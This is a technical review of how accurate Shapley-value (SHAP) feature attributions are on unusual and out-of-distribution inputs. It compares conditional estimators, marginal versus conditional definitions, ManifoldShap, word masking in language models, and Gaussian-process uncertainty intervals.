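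Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to this kind of error. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the feature with the highest SHAP value was unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets, and that the cause was randomness in training when features are strongly correlated. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated 600 records with 1,000 features, of which ten carried a signal. Attributions from a single fitted model put only four of the ten among the top 12, and assigned zero to the feature with the strongest signal. Combining attributions from 1,000 refitted models put eight in the top 12. Attributions can be exact for each fitted model and still vary, because the models differ.

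### How unusual the test records were

The training and test records came from the same distribution, which limits how unusual the test records could be. By any measure of distance, we should expect about four of the 1,000 training records to lie further out than the most remote of the 250 test records. There is only about a one in five chance that any test record lies beyond all the training records. Olsen therefore studied atypical inputs but not out-of-distribution ones, in the terms used earlier.

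For comparison, only about two records in a billion would be more unusual than (2, −2) in the earlier example. The reasons for Olsen's trend suggest that errors get worse on such inputs, but the study does not measure how fast they grow or whether the methods keep the same ranking.

Straight-line distance is also a crude measure of unusualness, even in this simulation, because it ignores the correlations. For two neighbouring features, the pairs (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the centre, but about 7% of records have a more unusual pair than (2, 2) and only about one in 3,000 has a more unusual pair than (2, −2).

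Like the Mahalanobis distance, Olsen's measure fails when the data form several clusters. Suppose that half the records have values around −4 and half around 4, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster. An auditor using Olsen's colouring would treat a record at 0 as the safest. Yet among 1,000 training records, we would expect 0.08 to fall within 0.25 of it, compared with about 99 for a record at 4. Olsen notes that his measure does not suit such data. Real data can have this shape, as one of the blood measurements in the diabetes data mentioned earlier has more than one peak. An estimate of the local density, or the distance to the nearest few training records, would be a better guide.

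### Choosing an estimator

Olsen's study extends a much larger comparison by Olsen and colleagues, which uses the same eight normally distributed features with four levels of dependence, from independent features to a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours. The responses range from a linear function to cosines with four interacting pairs. The larger comparison also includes other predictive models and features from the Burr distribution, which is skewed and heavy-tailed.

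The study covers the kinds of estimator described earlier. It uses "parametric" for those that fit a named family of distributions and "generative" for those that learn to produce completions without assuming a family.

Parametric methods were usually the most accurate when they assumed the right family of distributions, or nearly the right one. If the family is unknown, the researchers recommend a generative method or separate regressions similar in form to the model being explained, such as a random forest to explain a random forest. Separate regressions did relatively better when the features were highly dependent. When features have little or no dependence, the simplest choice is to assume independence.

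In a live system, the choice of method may depend on speed. In the experiment that Olsen later reused, the normal method took about nine seconds per explanation. Projection pursuit, a type of separate regression, took under two minutes to train and then explained all 250 records in less than a second. The researchers suggest that developers build such a regression alongside the predictive model and deploy them together.

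These recommendations rest on averages over test records, and some look less safe at the edge of the data. The study describes the Gaussian copula as more robust than the plain normal method when the data are not normal. The copula keeps each feature's observed distribution and uses the normal distribution only to model the dependence between features. According to the appendix, it gives little probability to several features being extreme together. If extremes do coincide, as they might for financial losses, the copula would be wrong mainly in the outer region, where few records could reveal the error.

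It also begins by converting each value to its rank among the training values. Every value above the largest one seen in training gets the same top rank, whether it is just above that maximum or ten times as large, unless the software adds a rule for such cases.

The methods ranked in nearly the same order when the training set had 100 or 5,000 records instead of 1,000, and in some experiments 20,000, although assuming independence did relatively better with 100. Errors tended to fall as the training set grew, but the researchers caution against comparing errors across training set sizes, because the model being explained changes too. They do not report whether the gap in error between central and remote records narrowed with more data.

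### Scoring estimators without the true values

Real data come without true attributions, so researchers can't compute the MAE. Olsen and colleagues instead use the squared-difference score mentioned earlier, $\text{MSE}_v$:

$$\text{MSE}_v=\frac{1}{N_S\,N_{\text{test}}}\sum_{S}\sum_{i}\bigl(f(x^i)-\hat v(S,x^i)\bigr)^2$$

Here $N_S$ is the number of coalitions, leaving out the empty and the full one. Even a perfect estimator does not score zero, because knowing some of the features does not determine the prediction. But on average the score splits neatly:

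$$\underbrace{\mathbb E(f-\hat v)^2}_{\text{estimated by MSE}_v}=\underbrace{\mathbb E(v-\hat v)^2}_{\text{error of the estimator}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E(f-v)^2}_{\text{same for every estimator}}$$

The last term depends only on the model and the data, so a lower score means a more accurate estimator. In the two-feature example with $f=x_1+x_2$ and a correlation of 0.8, the last term is 0.36, which is therefore the score of the exact conditional expectation. Assuming independence scores 1. With real data we could compute the 1 but would not know that the lowest possible score was 0.36, so we could use the score to rank methods but not to tell how close the best one is to the truth.

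It also evaluates the expected predictions rather than the attributions. If the estimates are too high for one coalition and too low for another, the errors may or may not cancel out in the Shapley formula. In the simulations, where both measures were available, they ranked the methods very similarly.

An auditor cannot use the score to check an estimator on a single unusual record. At (2, −2), the correct expected predictions are 3.6 and −3.6 while the prediction is 0, so the exact answer has a squared difference of 12.96 for both coalitions. At (2, 2), the squared difference is 0.16. The exact estimator appears 81 times worse at (2, −2) only because the prediction there is further from the expected predictions.

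Grouping records by how unusual the whole record is has the same flaw. But the split still holds if, for each coalition, we group records by how unusual the known features alone are. Within such a group, a lower average score would again mean a better estimator. Because the floor could differ between groups, this could show which method is best at the edge, but not how much worse the estimates are there than at the centre.

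### TabPFN as the estimator

Olsen and Christensen updated the comparison in February 2026 with TabPFN, the pretrained network introduced earlier. To estimate the expected prediction for a coalition, they give the network the training records, restricted to that coalition's columns, and the model's prediction for each record. They also give it the same columns of the record to explain, and it returns an estimate in one pass. For eight features, they do this for 254 coalitions and put the results into the Shapley formula.

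Another approach gave TabPFN all the columns at once and marked the unknown ones as missing. This did poorly, probably because TabPFN's synthetic training tables rarely had entire columns missing. Adding examples with missing columns helped, but estimating each coalition separately still worked better overall.

They first repeated Olsen's experiment, with the same kind of response and all four levels of dependence. TabPFN was the most accurate of the regression methods. At correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 it also beat the generative methods, but the parametric methods, which assumed normal or nearly normal data, were still more accurate. TabPFN did worse when the model being explained was a random forest, whose output changes in steps rather than smoothly.

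The same weakness appears in the scores on real data. For the Abalone data, a smooth model predicts the age of 4,177 shellfish from their measurements. For the Wine data, a random forest predicts a quality score for 1,599 red wines from their chemical measurements. The table gives $\text{MSE}_v$, so lower is better within each column. VAEAC is a generative neural network.

| Estimator | Abalone (8 features) | Wine (11 features) |
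|---|---|---|
| Assume independence | 9.144 | 0.145 |
| VAEAC | 1.180 | 0.093 |
| Random forest for each coalition | 1.259 | 0.071 |
| TabPFN, best variant | 1.142 | 0.129 |

On Abalone, TabPFN improved on the previous best score by about 3% and cut the running time from roughly 12 hours to 4 minutes, though on different hardware. Olsen and Christensen describe it as slightly worse than the tree-based regressions on Wine. That seems generous, because TabPFN improved on the score for assuming independence by only about a fifth as much as the random forest did, a comparison the unknown floor doesn't affect. Some other TabPFN variants scored 0.144 or 0.145, which is almost no improvement over assuming independence.

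Olsen and Christensen do not break these results down by distance from the data. Their plots show the error for each test record in the simulation, and they mention that an older version of TabPFN had a few more pronounced outliers at higher correlations, but they do not say where those records lay. TabPFN's better averages could come entirely from the centre of the data, where most test records are. Pretraining might help where data are sparse, because the model has learned how relationships in tables usually continue, but it might equally make a wrong continuation look smooth and plausible. The comparison does not show which happens, although rerunning the simulation and sorting the errors by density would take little work.

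### Theory about average error

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly followed up Olsen's record-by-record analysis. Recent statistical theory has mostly dealt with average error, under conditions that exclude the difficult regions. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, for example, assumes that all the data lie within a bounded region where their density never falls below some positive level, which excludes tails where data are sparse.

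*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) bounds the average squared error of estimated attributions. One of its assumptions limits how many times more likely any combination of values would be if the known and unknown features were independent. For the two-feature example with correlation 0.8, this ratio is 0.1 at (2, 2) but about 5 million at (2, −2), and it has no upper limit. Records that break the correlation therefore cause correlated normal data to fail the assumption.

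*Shapley Curves* (Miftachov, Keilbar and Härdle, 2022) addresses the question more directly because it derives the error at a single point. It compares fitting a separate regression for each coalition with fitting one full regression and averaging out the unknown features. With large samples, the two methods have the same variance, but the second has a larger bias. Both use local linear regression, and a standard result is that its variance at a point is inversely proportional to the density of the data there. For one standard normal feature, the density at 3 is about a ninetieth of the density at 0, so the standard error would be about 9.5 times as large with the same smoothing and noise. This supports Olsen's explanation for methods that rely on nearby records. The theory applies to points within the range of the data, and the estimates describe the true relationship between features and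 response rather than the behaviour of a fitted model.

All of these results concern conditional attributions, which an auditor may not have. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) write in *shapr* that almost all other software packages compute only the marginal version. Estimation error is a smaller problem for marginal attributions. In the calculation with $0.8\,g(x_1,x_2)$, averaging over 1,000 background records gives the marginal expected value at $x_1=3$ with a standard error of about 0.3, compared with 9.5 for the conditional value from nearby records. But the marginal value is 2.4 and the conditional value is 21.6, so the choice of definition matters more at this input than the estimation error of either method.

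## An outlier detector with known causes: explanations that ignore how features vary together

Marginal Shapley values avoid the estimation problems described so far, but calculating them requires running the model on many records that could never occur. It is usually hard to tell how much harm this does, because nobody knows the right explanation. In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) built a dataset for which the right explanation was known.

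### Five features that break the pattern

The synthetic dataset has 10,000 records with 20 features each. Every record has a hidden value $z$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 99% of the records, all 20 features are drawn from a normal distribution with mean $z$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features centre on the opposite value. An outlier might have $x_1$ to $x_5$ near 1 and $x_6$ to $x_{20}$ near 0, and it is an outlier because these two groups of features disagree.

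The model was an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and flags records that take only a few splits to isolate. Frye and colleagues fitted one at each of eight noise levels, from $\sigma=0.01$ to $\sigma=0.15$, and all eight classified the records with 100% accuracy. They computed marginal and conditional Shapley values by sampling from the known distributions, so a badly fitted estimator could not distort either. They counted an explanation as wrong unless $x_1$ to $x_5$ received the five largest attributions.

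For one outlier at $\sigma=0.05$, the marginal values ranked $x_7$, a normal feature, above $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. The conditional values ranked the five deviating features highest. Across the outliers, a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at $\sigma=0.15$. The conditional error rate was far lower throughout.

The test is strict because a single misplaced feature makes an explanation wrong. A random ranking would have only a 1 in 15,504 chance of passing, so the marginal values clearly contained much of the information needed to find the five features. But the task was also easy, since even at $\sigma=0.15$ fewer than one reading in 2,000 falls on the wrong side of 0.5, and anyone looking at the 20 numbers could pick out the five that disagree.

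The conditional values had an advantage because they were computed from the exact distribution. In a real audit, that distribution would have to be estimated from data with only about 50 outliers of each type. Estimation would be even harder for a new kind of fault. For example, if $x_6$ to $x_{10}$ broke the pattern instead, some coalitions would contain $x_6$ near 1 and $x_{11}$ near 0, a pair that matches no training record.

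### Why normal features get credit

For the outlier with $x_1$ to $x_5$ near 1 and the rest near 0, one possible coalition is $x_6$ to $x_{10}$. These five known values are all near 0, so the conditional calculation nearly always fills in the other fifteen features with values near 0 too, and the detector receives a normal record. The marginal calculation fills them in from a random background record, and half of those records have values near 1. The detector then receives a record with five features near 0 and fifteen near 1, a pattern found in neither the normal records nor the real outliers. Frye and colleagues call such composites splices, and write that the marginal calculation "fabricates outliers".

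A simplified detector shows what this does to the attributions. Suppose it returns 1 if some features are near 0 and others near 1, and returns 0 if they all agree. Ignore the 1% of outliers in the background data. The marginal value function is then 0 for the empty coalition, 1/2 for a coalition of features that agree with each other, and 1 for a coalition that already contains a disagreement. When the features are revealed in random order, the first one always contributes 1/2, whichever it is. The first feature to contradict it contributes the other 1/2. Hence

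$$\phi_{\text{deviating}}=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{20}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{15}{20}\cdot\tfrac15=0.1,\qquad \phi_{\text{normal}}=\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{20}+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac5{20}\cdot\tfrac1{15}=0.033$$

Under the conditional definition, the expected output stays at about 0 until a disagreement appears, so the contradicting feature gets all the credit.

| Definition | Each of the 5 deviating features | Each of the 15 normal features | Total for the normal features |
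|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.100 | 0.033 | 0.50 |
| Conditional | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.25 |

Both definitions rank the features correctly for this idealised detector, so splicing alone does not explain the errors. But it does halve the gap between the deviating and the normal features, from 0.133 to 0.067. A real isolation forest, by contrast, gives different scores to different splices, and nothing in the training data determined whether a splice with an odd $x_7$ should score higher than one with an odd $x_2$. The forest's perfect accuracy covers only real records, so it is no evidence about those scores. Frye and colleagues consider this use of a model outside its training region the clearest reason to avoid marginal values.

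The problem gets worse as the input becomes more unusual. In the earlier example of two normal features with a correlation of 0.8, when $x_1=0$ is known, about 3% of the splices fall outside the smallest region that contains 99.9% of records. The share rises to 39% at $x_1=2$, 86% at $x_1=3$ and 100% at $x_1=5$. A marginal explanation of an extreme record can therefore depend mostly on outputs that the model would almost never produce in normal use. A model's owner could exploit this dependence to mislead an audit.

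### True to the model or true to the data

Marginal values still have the merit of giving exactly zero to any feature the model ignores, since changing that feature never changes the output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* reports disagreement about whether this is desirable. Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature with no effect on the output, while Adler and colleagues want an explanation to pick up indirect influence, where the model uses a feature only through related features. Another advantage, noted earlier, is that marginal values exist for every input.

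The outlier experiment does not refute this defence. Frye and colleagues judged the explanations by which features in the data broke the usual correlations, whereas a marginal value measures how the forest's output changes when parts of the record change. If the forest reacts more strongly to $x_7$ than to $x_2$ across the splices, the marginal ranking describes the forest correctly, but it doesn't explain to the auditor why the record is odd.

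In the paper that gave the dispute its name, Chen and colleagues similarly argue that neither definition is right in general, and that the choice depends on whether the attributions should be true to the model or true to the data. Sarpong and Commey cite Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum as recommending marginal values for almost all uses, on the grounds that the conditional version confuses association with causation. They cite Aas and colleagues for the opposite view in risk management, where marginal values can give implausibly large attributions to highly correlated features. In their own summary, Sarpong and Commey assign marginal values to debugging and conditional values to measuring how well a feature predicts under the observed data.

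Gene expression research is an example of the second use, because the scientist uses the model only to learn about a disease. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) reports that conditional values identified more of the true underlying variables in data on a type of blood cancer. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice a source of controversy.

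Frye and colleagues used survey data to train a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD, based on their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the original forest's conditional values, averaged over the data. Conditional values therefore indicate which features carry information about the outcome, at least when the model has learned the data well.

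Two models with the same outputs on all realistic inputs get the same conditional Shapley values, however differently they calculate those outputs. Frye and colleagues count this as a strength, but it is much less attractive when the input is out of distribution. Suppose two sensors always gave identical readings in training, with an average of zero. Model A returns $x_1$ and model B returns $x_2$, so their outputs match on all the training data. If one sensor then fails and the input is (2, −2), model A returns 2 and model B returns −2.

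An auditor investigating model A now needs to know that it used only the first sensor. The marginal values, 2 and 0, show this correctly. The conditional values are 3 and −1, so the unused sensor appears to have lowered the prediction. It is reasonable to disregard how a model behaves off the manifold when reviewing an ordinary decision, but not when the input itself was off the manifold, because that behaviour then produced the decision.

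### Restricting the queries to plausible points

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, proposed a compromise called ManifoldShap. Two of the three had co-written the case for marginal values with Janzing. Their method makes the same splices as the marginal calculation but discards the implausible ones. If $Z$ is the set of plausible points, the value function is

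$$v_Z(S)=\frac{\mathbb E\left[f(x^*_S,X_{\bar S})\,\mathbf 1\{(x^*_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\}\right]}{\mathbb P\left((x^*_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\right)}$$

The user chooses $Z$, which could be the set of points where the data density exceeds some threshold, or the smallest region that holds, say, 99.9% of the data. In practice an auditor has to estimate $Z$, for example by training a classifier to recognise unrealistic records. Taufiq and colleagues prove that changing the model outside $Z$ does not affect the attributions.

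The restriction brings back some of the dependence on correlations that marginal values avoid. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, the two features have a correlation of 0.8, and $Z$ is the 99.9% region. At the input (2, 2), $x_2$ gets 0 under the marginal definition and 0.8 under the conditional one. ManifoldShap gives it 0.31, because knowing that $x_2=2$ rules out the lower values of $x_1$. Taufiq and colleagues' guarantee that an ignored feature gets zero credit applies only if $Z$ is a box, with a separate permitted range for each feature. A box wide enough to include the ordinary values of both features would also include (2, −2), which the correlation makes very unlikely.

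They measured the trade-off on 500 simulated points with a correlation of 0.85, again using a function that returns $x_1$. The marginal values ranked $x_1$ first for every point. ManifoldShap ranked $x_2$ first for 4% of the points, and the conditional values for more than 30%. They then used a function that matched the first one inside the 99.9% region but also depended on $x_2$ outside it. The marginal values ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the points, compared with about 10% for ManifoldShap. Given the proof, ManifoldShap's increase from 4% presumably comes from errors in estimating the region.

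ManifoldShap also has trouble when plausible points are scarce, as Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge. In the outlier data, for example, when $x_1$ is known to be near 1 and $x_6$ near 0, only one background record in 200 completes them to a pattern that occurs in the data. The average therefore uses only about 50 of the 10,000 records, the same few that a conditional estimator would have to use.

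### When the input itself is implausible

ManifoldShap is defined only for inputs inside $Z$. If an auditor drew $Z$ around the outlier detector's normal records, they could not use ManifoldShap to explain any of the records the detector is supposed to flag.

In the two-feature model $f=x_1+x_2$, the input (2, −2) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 40, well outside the 99.9% region, which ends at 13.8. If only $x_1=2$ is known, many values of $x_2$ are plausible, and the expected output is 2.63. If both features are known, the only candidate is (2, −2), which the method discards, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. With more features, the same happens for every coalition that contains both of the clashing values.

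One remedy is to admit the input as an exception, which gives $x_1$ an attribution of 2.63, between the marginal and conditional values. But with ten features, the input would be the only admissible point whenever both clashing values were known. The expected output would then equal the actual prediction whatever else was known, so the other eight features would get no credit in those coalitions, as happened with exact matching.

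Another option is to enlarge $Z$ until it includes the input, but $Z$ then keeps 98% of the splices at $x_1=2$, so the restriction has little effect.

| Definition | Expected output if only $x_1=2$ is known | Attribution of $x_1$ at (2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2 | 2 |
| ManifoldShap, 99.9% region | 2.63 | undefined |
| ManifoldShap, input added as an exception | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| ManifoldShap, region enlarged to reach the input | 2.06 | 2.06 |
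| Conditional | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Software could also report that the input lies outside the plausible region and give no explanation. That is probably the most honest output, and it is useful in an audit, but it leaves the decision unexplained. The marginal values can still help if the auditor treats them as a record of how the model responds to swapped feature values. In that case, it is better to look at some individual swaps as well as their average.

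### Deleted words

In text, the features are usually words, and an explanation method has to delete or replace the unknown ones. A five-word sentence has 32 coalitions, and most are fragments that nobody would write. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) ask what determines a language model's output on such fragments, and imagine training BERT, an early language model, to judge the sentiment of single words. The explanation method replaces the word with a mask symbol and compares the two outputs. The symbol never appeared in the sentiment data, so the output for it depends largely on the random starting weights and the settings of the training run. The explanation therefore depends on them too, although its reader expects it to reflect what the model learned from data.

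Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the inputs of BERT and the related model RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured how far accuracy fell, on the assumption that a larger fall meant a less familiar input. Accuracy fell least when they hid the words from the model's attention mechanism or replaced them with the mask symbol. Averaging over plausible words proposed by a language model, the nearest equivalent to the conditional approach, regularly left accuracy more than 10 points lower than the best method did.

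That result is surprising if plausible replacements are supposed to solve the problem, but accuracy may be a poor measure of familiarity here, because a plausible word can change a sentence's meaning. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) gives the example of the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT classifier correctly labels as negative. One of the completions that keep "plot" is "plot is fun but brief", which the model gives a 3% probability of being negative. Replacing "plot" with "practice" raises that probability to 51%. Both sentences are readable, yet the comparison makes "plot" look like a strongly positive word. Lu found that attributions using random or conditional replacements usually identified "fun" and "confusing" as the most influential words but often misranked "plot" and "but". This is a single sentence, and the reference ranking came from testing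 candidates proposed by language researchers, so the example shows only that the error can happen.

Hase and colleagues addressed this by training the model on texts with words removed, so that such texts would no longer be out of distribution. Accuracy on these texts rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average. The differences between the ways of removing words nearly disappeared. A developer can do this before release, but an auditor can't, because retraining produces a different model from the one under audit.

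SHAP may have the same weakness on newer language models. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, gave a small chat model, Gemma-2 2B, pairs of statements that differed in a few words, one sensible and the other not. SHAP explanations of the model's answers for the sensible statements gave those words higher average scores than the rest in only 12% of cases. They attribute this to word combinations that the model had probably never seen. Activation patching, which copies internal states from a run on one statement into a run on the other, favoured those words in nearly 95% of cases. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since patching uses both statements, which differ only in those words. It also doesn't establish that unfamiliar text caused SHAP's poor result.

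*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) provides more direct evidence from current language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Delaunay explained their decisions with KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions, and deleted the words left out of each coalition. To check the explanations for one small model, he removed the highest-ranked words and recorded the average fall in the probability of the original answer. He then repeated the check with a mask placeholder, which models of this type were not given in pretraining. The figures below are for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

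| Words removed | Fall in probability, words deleted | Fall in probability, words masked |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked highest by KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| Chosen at random | 0.195 | 0.297 |

Masking random words lowered the probability 1.5 times as much as deleting them did. The placeholder seems to disturb the model whichever word it replaces, which makes important and unimportant words harder to tell apart. Deletion works better here, but Delaunay notes that it can also produce unnatural text and suggests filling the gaps with neutral wording from the same subject area.

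The same study shows that Shapley values can work well despite these inputs. Delaunay instructed the models to classify a medical note as an emergency if it contained certain code words, such as "saffron", and explained cases in which they obeyed. For rules with one, two or three code words, 97% to 98% of the words that KernelSHAP ranked highest were the right ones. When either of two code words was enough, a method that deletes one word at a time achieved only 64%, because the other word still triggered the rule. A code word has the same effect whether or not the rest of the note makes sense, so broken text does little harm. In the outlier detector, each value was normal on its own, and splicing destroyed the only thing that mattered, its relation to the other values.

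## A model trained on men and applied to women: do uncertainty estimates give warning?

An inaccurate attribution does less harm if it comes with an error bar that widens when the attribution is unreliable. Since estimation errors tend to grow with distance from the training data, the bars should be widest on unusual inputs. Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023), in *Explaining the Uncertain*, tested this by training a model only on men and explaining its predictions for women. The bars generally widened, but the width of the bar for sex, the one feature that separated the women from the training data by design, stayed close to zero.

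### How a Gaussian process expresses uncertainty

Their model was a Gaussian process, which predicts a normal distribution for each input instead of a single number. It starts from a prior, a broad distribution over possible functions, and a kernel $k$, which measures how similar two inputs are and so how closely their outputs should agree. Training data narrow the distribution, mostly near the training records. The variance that remains at an input $x$ is

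$$\tilde k(x,x)=k(x,x)-k(x,X)\,[K+\sigma^2I]^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

where $X$ stands for the training records, $K$ for the kernel values between them and $\sigma^2$ for the noise variance. The subtracted term is what the data contribute, and it vanishes when $x$ resembles no training record. Take the common radial basis function kernel, $e^{-(x-x')^2/2}$, with a single training record at 0 and a noise variance of 0.1. The standard deviation of the prediction is then 0.30 at $x=0$, 0.82 at $x=1$ and 1.00, the prior's own value, at $x=3$.

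If the function is uncertain, so is its expected output for each coalition. Shapley values are weighted sums of these expected outputs, so they follow a normal distribution too:

$$\phi\sim\mathcal N\left(A\,\mathbb E[\mathbf v],\;A\,\mathrm{Var}[\mathbf v]\,A^{\top}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf v$ lists the expected outputs for all coalitions and the matrix $A$ holds the Shapley weights. Chau and colleagues call this method GP-SHAP. It uses the conditional definition and plugs in an estimate of how the features vary together, so its intervals don't account for error in that estimate.

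The uncertainty of an attribution depends on the covariances in $\mathrm{Var}[\mathbf v]$ as well as the variances. Suppose $v(\{1,2\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ each have an uncertainty of 10, but their errors are always identical. The difference between them is then known exactly, and only differences enter a Shapley value. An attribution can therefore have a narrow interval even when the prediction is very uncertain.

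### The male-to-female test

Chau and colleagues trained a model on the men in the diabetes records mentioned earlier to predict how far the disease would progress. They then explained its predictions for the same men, for the women, and for the women's records with the values multiplied by two and by three. The model's predictive uncertainty rose at each step, and so did the average uncertainty of the attributions.

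They used BayesGP-SHAP, a variant that adds the uncertainty from evaluating only some of the coalitions. In their separate test on Californian house prices, this added uncertainty was about the same size for every feature. If that also held here, it must have been tiny, because the total uncertainty for sex was near zero. In that case, the widening came from the model, as they say.

The first step of the test does not show how much of the increase in interval width was due to sex, because the men's records were the training data itself, and unseen men would also have had wider intervals. Multiplying the women's records makes their values more extreme but no more characteristic of women. There were also no correct attributions to compare with, so we can't tell whether the wider intervals were wide enough.

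According to the paper, the exception occurs because sex is constant within each dataset, which makes it a null player, a feature that never changes the expected output. If everyone in the reference population is a woman, learning that a patient is a woman adds no information. $v(S\cup\{\text{sex}\})$ and $v(S)$ are therefore the same uncertain quantity, and their difference is exactly zero.

That settles the matter for the men. For the women it depends on which records supply the averages. The published algorithm takes them from the training records, or from a smaller set of points that represents them, and here those would be male. With a radial basis function kernel, adding sex to a coalition then multiplies the estimated expected output by

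$$c=e^{-d^2/2\ell^2}$$

where $d$ is the numerical gap between the codes for men and women and $\ell$ is the kernel's length scale for sex. The attribution stays near zero only if $c$ is close to 1, which means that the model treats men and women as nearly identical. If sex has its own length scale, data on men alone cannot determine it, so $c$ would reflect the starting settings. The paper does not report it.

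### Where the uncertainty about sex goes

An auditor who compared the two groups would get a general warning from the wider bars. But the bar for sex would suggest that sex almost certainly contributed nothing, a conclusion that records of men alone cannot support.

A simpler model shows where the missing uncertainty can end up. Let the predicted score be $w_1\times\text{BMI}+w_2\times\text{sex}$, with BMI in standard deviations from its mean and sex coded 0 for men and 1 for women. Suppose the men's records give $w_1=5\pm0.5$ but no information about $w_2$, which keeps its prior of $0\pm10$. The table gives the marginal attributions, plus or minus one standard deviation, for a woman whose BMI is two standard deviations above the mean.

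| Background data | Attribution of BMI | Attribution of sex | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men only | 10 ± 1 | 0 ± 10 | 0 ± 0 |
| Half men, half women | 10 ± 1 | 0 ± 5 | 0 ± 5 |
| Women only | 10 ± 1 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 10 |

The prediction is uncertain by about 10 in every row. With a background of women only, all the uncertainty about sex is in the average prediction, where someone reading the feature bars would miss it. The framework of Chau and colleagues requires this average, the value of the empty coalition, to be a constant. So an auditor who wants to see the uncertainty about sex should include men in the background data. This works for marginal values. Conditional values are undefined against a background of men only, because no man in it has sex = 1.

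It also requires a model that represents its uncertainty about $w_2$. Most deployed models do not, and Chau and colleagues note that their algorithms may not apply directly even to other probabilistic models, such as Bayesian neural networks.

### Intervals that shrink far from the data

GP-SHAP's estimator has another problem on extreme inputs. It calculates each expected output as a weighted sum of the model's outputs at the training records, with weights based on similarity. Under a radial basis function kernel, these weights and the estimated variance all tend to zero for a record far from the training records. In the earlier example with one training record, the single feature's attribution is the prediction minus a constant, so the two standard deviations below should be equal.

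| Distance from the training record | Standard deviation of the prediction | Standard deviation of the attribution by GP-SHAP's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.003 |

With many training records, the interval can widen before it collapses. The reported widening suggests that the tripled records had not yet reached the region of collapse, but a sufficiently extreme record would get an attribution with almost no stated uncertainty.

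### Other intervals, and the errors they cover

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (2023) lists three sources of error in a related calculation: learning a model from limited data, filling in the features outside a coalition, and sampling the coalitions. Most interval methods cover only one of these.

A model with thirty features has more than a billion coalitions, so software evaluates only a sample of them. BayesSHAP, by Dylan Slack and colleagues, estimates the error this causes. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) estimates it with a Gaussian process over coalitions instead of inputs, and uses that process to choose which coalitions to evaluate next. Evaluating more coalitions removes this uncertainty. When Chau and colleagues evaluated 65,536 coalitions on breast cancer data, the BayesSHAP standard deviations averaged 0.0002, while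 the uncertainty from their Gaussian process over inputs remained. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) avoids sampling for one class of models.

None of this helps if the value for a coalition is wrong. For the earlier record (5, 1), exact matching evaluates every coalition, so an interval that covers only coalition-sampling error would have zero width, even though the answer of 5 is wrong.

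**The fitted model.** In *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions*, Utkin, Konstantinov and Vishniakov (2021) allow for limited training data by replacing each predicted distribution over classes with a set of distributions, so each Shapley value becomes an interval. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) keeps a tree's splits fixed and varies each leaf's output over the values it could take if the leaf had received a few more training records. If 40 of a leaf's 50 training records belong to the target class, two more records would put the probability between 40/52 and 42/52, or 0.77 to 0.81.

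The paper suggests that such intervals can represent moderate distribution shift. But their width depends on how many training records are in the leaf, not on how far the new record is from them. A man 246 cm tall may share a leaf with hundreds of men around 190 cm and would then get the same narrow interval.

RoSHAP, the method of Xiang and colleagues, measures how attributions vary when the training data are resampled and the model refitted. For each refit, it adds up the absolute attributions of a feature over the records left out of that sample. The feature's score is

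$$\text{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of refits in which the total is zero, $m_j$ is the median of the non-zero totals and $s_j$ is their standard deviation over all refits. A high score requires a feature to contribute often, strongly and consistently.

The score ranks features for the whole dataset, so it does not apply to one unusual record, but the refits can also show how much attributions vary for a single input. Xiang and colleagues refitted an image classifier 50 times and explained a photograph of a ship that most versions classified correctly. In one version the most important patch was in the water, and in another it was on the ship. They also cite work by Torgyn Shaikhina and colleagues in which attributions were especially unstable for out-of-distribution samples, so large variation may give some warning. An auditor would need the training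 data and procedure to measure this variation, and the result would describe the refitted models rather than the deployed one.

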